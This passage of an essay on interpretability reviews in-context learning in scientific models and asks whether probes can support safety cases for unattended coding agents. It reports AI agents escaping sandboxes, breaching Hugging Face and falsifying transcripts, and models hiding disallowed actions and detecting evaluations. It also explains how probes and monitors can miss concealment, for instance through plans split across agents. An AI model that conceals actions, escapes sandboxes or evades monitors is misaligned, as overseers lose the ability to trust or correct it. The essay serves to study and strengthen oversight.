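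Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested Evo 2 on 100 rules that turn one string of eight bits into another. They wrote 0 and 1 as randomly chosen nucleotides. If A stands for 0 and C for 1, an example of the rule "flip every bit" is ACACCCAA followed by CACAAACC, with a G before the next example. After the examples, the model received a new string and had to produce the output.

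Evo 2's accuracy rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the number of examples doubled. With 128 examples, the versions with 7 and 40 billion parameters both passed 40%. The accuracy of always guessing the most common output did not improve with more examples. The Qwen3 language models showed the same trend with digits in place of nucleotides, and the 14-billion-parameter version approached 35%.

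Evo 2 models were better at operations on the whole string, such as copying it (62.5% versus 12.5% for Qwen3), while Qwen3 models were better at rules that depend on counting, such as whether a string has more ones or zeros. Breslow and colleagues warn against concluding that Evo 2 is the better learner, because Qwen3 copies strings easily when the examples are formatted with arrows and line breaks.

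*Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities* (Breslow, Han and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to more kinds of data and added a control that shuffled the outputs among the examples, so the prompt contained the same strings in the wrong pairs. The table shows accuracy with the largest number of examples used for each model.

| Data | Model | Correct pairs | Shuffled pairs |
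|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 30.0% | 16.1% |
| DNA | Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | 33.2% | 15.2% |
| Integer sequences | NextTerm | 48.1% | 16.7% |
| Images | ImageGPT | 43.5% | 18.3% |
| Time series | TimesFM 2.5 | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Proteins | ProGen2 | 26.4% | 16.5% |

All six models benefited from the correct pairs. The size of the benefit can't be compared between rows because the formats differ. In the TimesFM test, for example, the researchers drew each bit as a wave pointing up or down. The control can also exaggerate the benefit, because when a rule has only two possible outputs, shuffling may show the model examples of the opposite rule.

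Correct pairs tended to help most on the same rules in every model except ImageGPT, with rank correlations between 0.35 and 0.89. Breslow and colleagues see this as a sign of a shared foundation. Some agreement is unavoidable, however, because correct pairs can't help any model with a rule that always gives the same output or one that is too hard for all of them. A simple non-neural learner might have a similar pattern of benefits, and comparing it with the six models would show how much of the agreement needs explaining.

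In-context learning also didn't appear in every model. A chess model showed no benefit from correct pairs, and a music model gained only about one percentage point. Both models are small, at about 50 million parameters, and a different string format might have worked better, so these results are weak evidence that the ability is absent.

### Similar behaviour, different machinery

None of this shows that Evo 2, which relies mostly on convolutions, contains induction heads. It might copy and match patterns in its few attention layers, its convolutions or both, and Breslow and colleagues do not determine which.

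*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) illustrates such a difference by comparing two language models. One of them, Mamba, has no attention heads. A short convolution mixes each token with the few before it, and Mamba then updates a running state of fixed size, one token at a time. It can still complete a repeated pair, predicting B after a second A if B followed the first.

Wang and colleagues patched Mamba's parts to find out how it predicts B after a second A when the pair A B appeared earlier. Information about the pair passes mainly through layer 17 of 24, where the convolution combines A and B and writes them into the running state one position after B. When A appears again, the model retrieves B from that state. In a transformer, the induction head reads directly from B's position. Wang and colleagues describe the two circuits as the same algorithm with a small difference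 in timing, although they compared them only qualitatively.

They also compared SAE features in Mamba and a Pythia transformer of similar size. The average correlation between a Pythia feature and its best match in Mamba was 0.74, slightly below the 0.76 between two Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. Mamba and Pythia were trained on the same text with the same tokenizer, so the comparison isolates the effect of architecture. It doesn't test the combined change in Evo 2, which differs from a language model in both architecture and data.

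### How reusable the components are

In one well-supported case, reusable components found in language models also appear in protein models. ESM-3 and ESM-C complete repeated segments using relative-position heads and induction heads like those in language models, even though they process sequences in both directions and were never trained on text. Induction heads therefore do not depend on human language. But the two models are closely related transformers, and repeating a segment is the task where induction heads seemed most likely to recur.

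The recurring parts suggest what to look for in a new model, but researchers still have to work out the number of heads, their positions and the contribution of the last layers for each network. Circuits made of protein-specific neurons or cell-model features take even more work, because language-model research offers little guidance on what those features should be.

The Mamba results suggest that models can share an algorithm even when different components carry it out. Searching Mamba for induction heads would have found nothing, but patching found the mechanism. The assumption is therefore safest as a claim about algorithms, and any claim about heads should be limited to transformers. Even the claim about algorithms is untested in Evo 2. Researchers could test it by giving the model a repeated stretch of DNA, corrupting one copy, and patching the attention layers and the convolutions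 separately.

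## What the results mean for safety cases built on interpretability

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The practice comes from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). For AI, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Interpretability can supply part of the evidence when a model's outputs might not reveal what it is doing.

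### A safety case in four premises

Suppose a company wants coding agents to work overnight with nobody watching, and worries that an agent will do something forbidden and hide it. The company fits a linear probe to the model's hidden states and pauses the agent whenever the probe's score passes a threshold. Its safety case could rest on four premises:

1. The hidden states contain a direction that separates concealment from honest work.
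2. The probe still finds that direction in situations unlike the ones used to build it.
3. The model acts on what the probe reads, so it can't conceal an action while the probe stays silent.
4. Nothing relevant to concealment lies outside the parts of the system that the probe examines.

If all four premises are true and the probe detects nothing, the agent is hiding nothing. If the company is 90% confident in each premise, given the ones before it, its confidence in all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

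A safety case needs the third premise because a language model changes whenever its developer trains it again. If a probe reads only a by-product of concealment, further training could remove the by-product and leave the concealment. The Evo 2 screen for resistance genes can rely on a by-product, because the genes in a sample don't change in response to the screen.

The company's safety case also depends on ordinary premises, such as the monitor being switched on. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report as saying that its current monitoring of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

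### What developers and institutes rely on now

Developers' current safety arguments rely mostly on text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability, the degree to which overseers can tell what a model is doing, a core pillar of the company's safety cases. Monitors could read hidden states, but OpenAI has so far relied on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works.

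These safety cases are also unfinished. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement-learning run continues, but its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". It acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard when each new level of capability brings new complexity. Anthropic's 2025 policy included a similar commitment, quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*, to develop an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels.

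Written reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for safety cases. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation that tests frontier models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues used 25 expert interviews in *Loss of Oversight* to assess how oversight might erode. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some of the properties that support oversight were weakening faster than they had anticipated. OpenAI expects the trend to continue because better pretraining helps models reason without writing anything down.

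This makes methods that read hidden states more attractive. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic calls for improving, evaluating and deploying them more urgently, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. Some are already in development, such as the probes in Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which detect when a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or a partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

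But official statements stop well short of treating such methods as sufficient. UK AISI holds that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning, and its *Technical primer* (2026) says that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. Such methods also played little role in the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked from about 1,300 transcripts, and the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of those it evaluated. Henry searched METR's 91-page report and didn't find the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic". METR couldn't query the main model involved, so their absence reflects a lack of access as well as the immaturity of the tools.

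Two leading interpretability teams have also moved away from trying to understand models fully, the goal that would have best supported the fourth premise. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can solve directly and measure. Anthropic's team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but Lindsey writes that it now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. No developer can build a near-term safety case on full understanding, though neither team has shown such understanding to be impossible.

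A probe could still be useful as a second monitor alongside one that reads text. Suppose the text monitor misses 10% of concealed actions and the probe misses 20%. If their errors are independent, only 2% of concealed actions get past both. If the probe misses everything the text monitor misses, 10% still get past. The safety case therefore needs evidence of how often both monitors miss the same action, which their separate accuracy scores don't provide.

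### The premises against the scientific results

The readability premise has the most support. In the monsoon network, linear probes recovered wind and pressure fields almost as well as non-linear ones, even though the network wasn't trained on text. But concealment has more in common with the targets that were difficult to probe. It is rare, like the heavy-rain days that a probe on the same network predicted poorly, and it combines several things, like the mixed series on which probes for Chronos and MOMENT lost accuracy. It is also hard to define. A company may sort its examples into "honest" and "deceptive" when the model doesn't represent that distinction, just as the Othello network didn't represent pieces as black and white.

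Raw-input baselines matter here because the probe adds little to the company's existing text monitor if a classifier that reads only an agent's transcript detects concealment just as well.

The scientific evidence is most discouraging on generalisation, because a safety monitor nearly always works on unfamiliar data. Real examples of concealment are scarce, so developers have to build probes from staged ones. The Evo 2 resistance probe still worked on short fragments with sequencing errors, but a Toto probe did worse on electricity prices than always guessing the average. High scores on familiar data would not have revealed this difference. The problem also occurs in text, where Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that probes built on SAE features often generalised worse than ordinary logistic regression when the test prompts changed in language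 or wording.

The evidence is mixed on whether models causally use the information that interpretability methods find in them. Strengthening GraphCast's cyclone feature made its forecast of Hurricane Ida more intense, and the collagen features changed ESM-2's predictions in the right place. But in nearly half of the cases where a probe read a parameter almost perfectly from a time-series model, the forecast showed less than half of the expected response.

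Even the successful edits show only that a signal can produce a behaviour, which isn't enough for the company. It can infer that the behaviour is absent when a probe doesn't detect the signal only if the behaviour can't happen without the signal. That kind of inference fails for TimesFM 3, because steep trends reach its forecasts without passing through the hidden states that a probe reads.

Completeness has the weakest support of the four. In the same example, an audit limited to weather-like features would have missed GraphCast's mesh feature, and one limited to the processor would have missed the encoder's contribution to the forecast. High faithfulness doesn't guarantee completeness, as the errors of ESM-2's isolated methionine circuit showed.

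For agents, the relevant system extends beyond one network. The Hugging Face breach involved hundreds of agents with a message board. A plan could be divided so that each agent sees only an innocent-looking part, and probing each agent separately might then reveal nothing suspicious.

### The argument from many sciences

One could still argue that the positive results are stronger evidence together than separately. Proteins, weather and electricity demand have little in common, and the networks studied range from ones that apply convolutions along a genome to ones that pass messages on a mesh. If researchers keep finding readable directions and interpretable features in such different networks, the likeliest explanation is that trained networks, including language models, generally work this way. *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls this idea universality and treats it as one of the field's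 core hypotheses.

The strength of the argument depends on how independent the findings are. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a positive finding is three times as likely if readability is general as if it isn't. Three independent findings would then multiply the odds in favour of generality by 27. If one shared cause explains all three, the second and third add almost no evidence, and the odds rise only about threefold.

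Researchers trained nearly all of the networks by gradient descent to predict missing or future data, and most have a residual stream. These shared causes are a serious objection to claims about every kind of neural network, but they only slightly weaken an inference about chatbots, whose training starts the same way. The bigger problem for that inference is that developers then train chatbots further, with rewards, to follow instructions and complete long tasks. None of the main scientific models went through anything comparable, and a model could learn to cheat or to hide its cheating during this later training.

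Publication bias is a greater concern. Someone who trains a sparse autoencoder on a weather model and finds nothing recognisable has less to publish than someone who finds a feature that tracks hurricanes. In early 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two negative results on practical tasks for sparse autoencoders in language models, and they found that number surprisingly low. The literature on scientific models does contain prominent failures, including the planetary-orbit and gene-regulation studies, but nobody knows how many unsuccessful attempts went unreported.

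Researchers also tend to look for what they know from text, as when they search for induction heads in protein models. They reuse tools across fields too. Goodfire sells versions of one product for language models, the life sciences, and robotics and vision. A shared tool can itself produce the same finding in different models, since SAEs return single-token features even from untrained networks. The most useful evidence for generality therefore comes from experiments that could easily have failed. In InterPLM, for example, the complex biological features disappeared when the researchers shuffled ESM-2's weights.

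Agreeing cases can only make a universal claim more probable, but a single clear exception refutes it. A developer therefore can't argue that models always use the information a probe decodes, because there are counterexamples among time-series models. The developer can still argue that a specific model uses the information a specific probe decodes, but that requires experiments on that model.

### Are language models too different?

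A defender of the company's probe could reply that failures in scientific models are weak evidence about a chatbot. The difference in training data is a good reason to think so. People write constantly about lying, so a language model can be expected to learn the concept of concealment from their text. Geneformer was trained only on ranked lists of expressed genes, without any descriptions of gene regulation.

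Some of the scientific failures aren't failures of interpretability. Posner and colleagues cite a study in which single-cell foundation models did no better than simpler baselines at predicting the effects of perturbing genes. If Geneformer never learned regulation, then finding no regulation inside it is the correct result, and such a finding doesn't harm a safety case. Researchers went wrong earlier, when they took attention maps for regulatory networks because the maps looked plausible. A developer could make the same mistake by trusting a feature labelled "honesty" because the label seems plausible.

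A chatbot also has a persona, a character that it acquires in training and keeps across conversations, and weather models offer no comparable way to test how this affects monitoring. The persona might make monitoring easier if the model represents its own dishonesty in the same way whether it is writing code or giving medical advice. It might also make monitoring harder, because a model that writes a novel about a swindler has to represent deceit without deceiving anyone, and a probe may not distinguish the character's lies from the model's own.

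The remaining differences, a reason to conceal and a suspicion of being tested, make a safety case harder to defend. GraphCast has no reason to mislead the people who study it, and its training didn't reward recognising an evaluation. Language models now show signs of both. Lindsey reports that Claude and other systems have tried to cover up disallowed actions. In UK AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Test awareness also undermines tests that only observe behaviour, which is a reason to develop interpretability. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, names Anthropic's work on test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on the team's change of direction.

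These differences make the scientific failures more worrying. A method that misleads researchers even when the model isn't resisting them needs more checking when the model might be. A probe that misses 5% of cases at random will catch 95% of attempts, but if a model's attempts are concentrated in the cases that the probe misses, the 5% measured beforehand will understate the risk. This can happen without any planning by the model. If developers retrain it whenever the probe raises an alarm, training will favour any form of the behaviour that the probe doesn't detect.

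This reasoning applies only to failures whose cause also exists in language models. A chatbot has no close counterpart to GraphCast's uneven mesh or to averaging over Toto's parallel series. However, reading a by-product, testing on data too similar to the training set and overlooking a second route to the output are also possible with a chatbot. The scientific results therefore indicate what a developer should check, but their error rates can't be applied to a monitor for concealment.

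### Test beds with known answers

The same scientific models could help check interpretability methods, because artificial time series come with known answers. Kantamneni and colleagues note that researchers often lack such answers for language models and so judge SAEs by substitutes such as reconstruction error.

A developer could use this to test a whole monitoring procedure before relying on it. One team would choose a property, such as pulse width, and generate the data. A second team, which doesn't know how the data were made, would build a probe using the same labelling, averaging and choice of layer as the real monitor, and then predict when the forecast will respond to the property and which edits will change the forecast. The first team could include cases where the right answer is negative, such as an untrained network or TimesFM 3 with its trend-removal step switched on, and the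 procedure would fail if it still reported a meaningful signal in every case.

Researchers could also add a crude adversary by fine-tuning a forecaster to lower the probe's score while keeping its forecasts the same, then see whether the second team notices. The network would conceal its use of the slope only in a mechanical sense, but the test would show how easily a monitor can stop detecting information that a network still uses.

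A monitor can pass all of these tests and still miss deception. If it catches all of *n* planted cases, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/*n*, so with 300 cases it could still miss about 1%. That limit covers only cases drawn in the same way as the planted ones, so a test on pulses planted in a time series doesn't limit how often the monitor could miss deception by a language model.

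The known answers are also mostly facts about the data. Someone who generates a series knows its slope but not how the network computes a forecast from the series. Researchers can therefore use a test bed to check readability and generalisation directly, and to check causal use by comparing changes in the input with changes in the output. A test bed is much less useful for checking completeness, since nobody has a full list of what happens inside Chronos either.

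For these reasons, a test bed is better suited to rejecting monitoring methods than to approving them. If a procedure can't establish whether a forecasting model uses a slope, developers have good reason not to trust it to detect concealment. If it can, it is worth testing on a harder case, such as language models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide a known fact. Those tests are also limited, because concealment that researchers train into a model on purpose may leave different traces in the hidden states from concealment that develops without their intending it.
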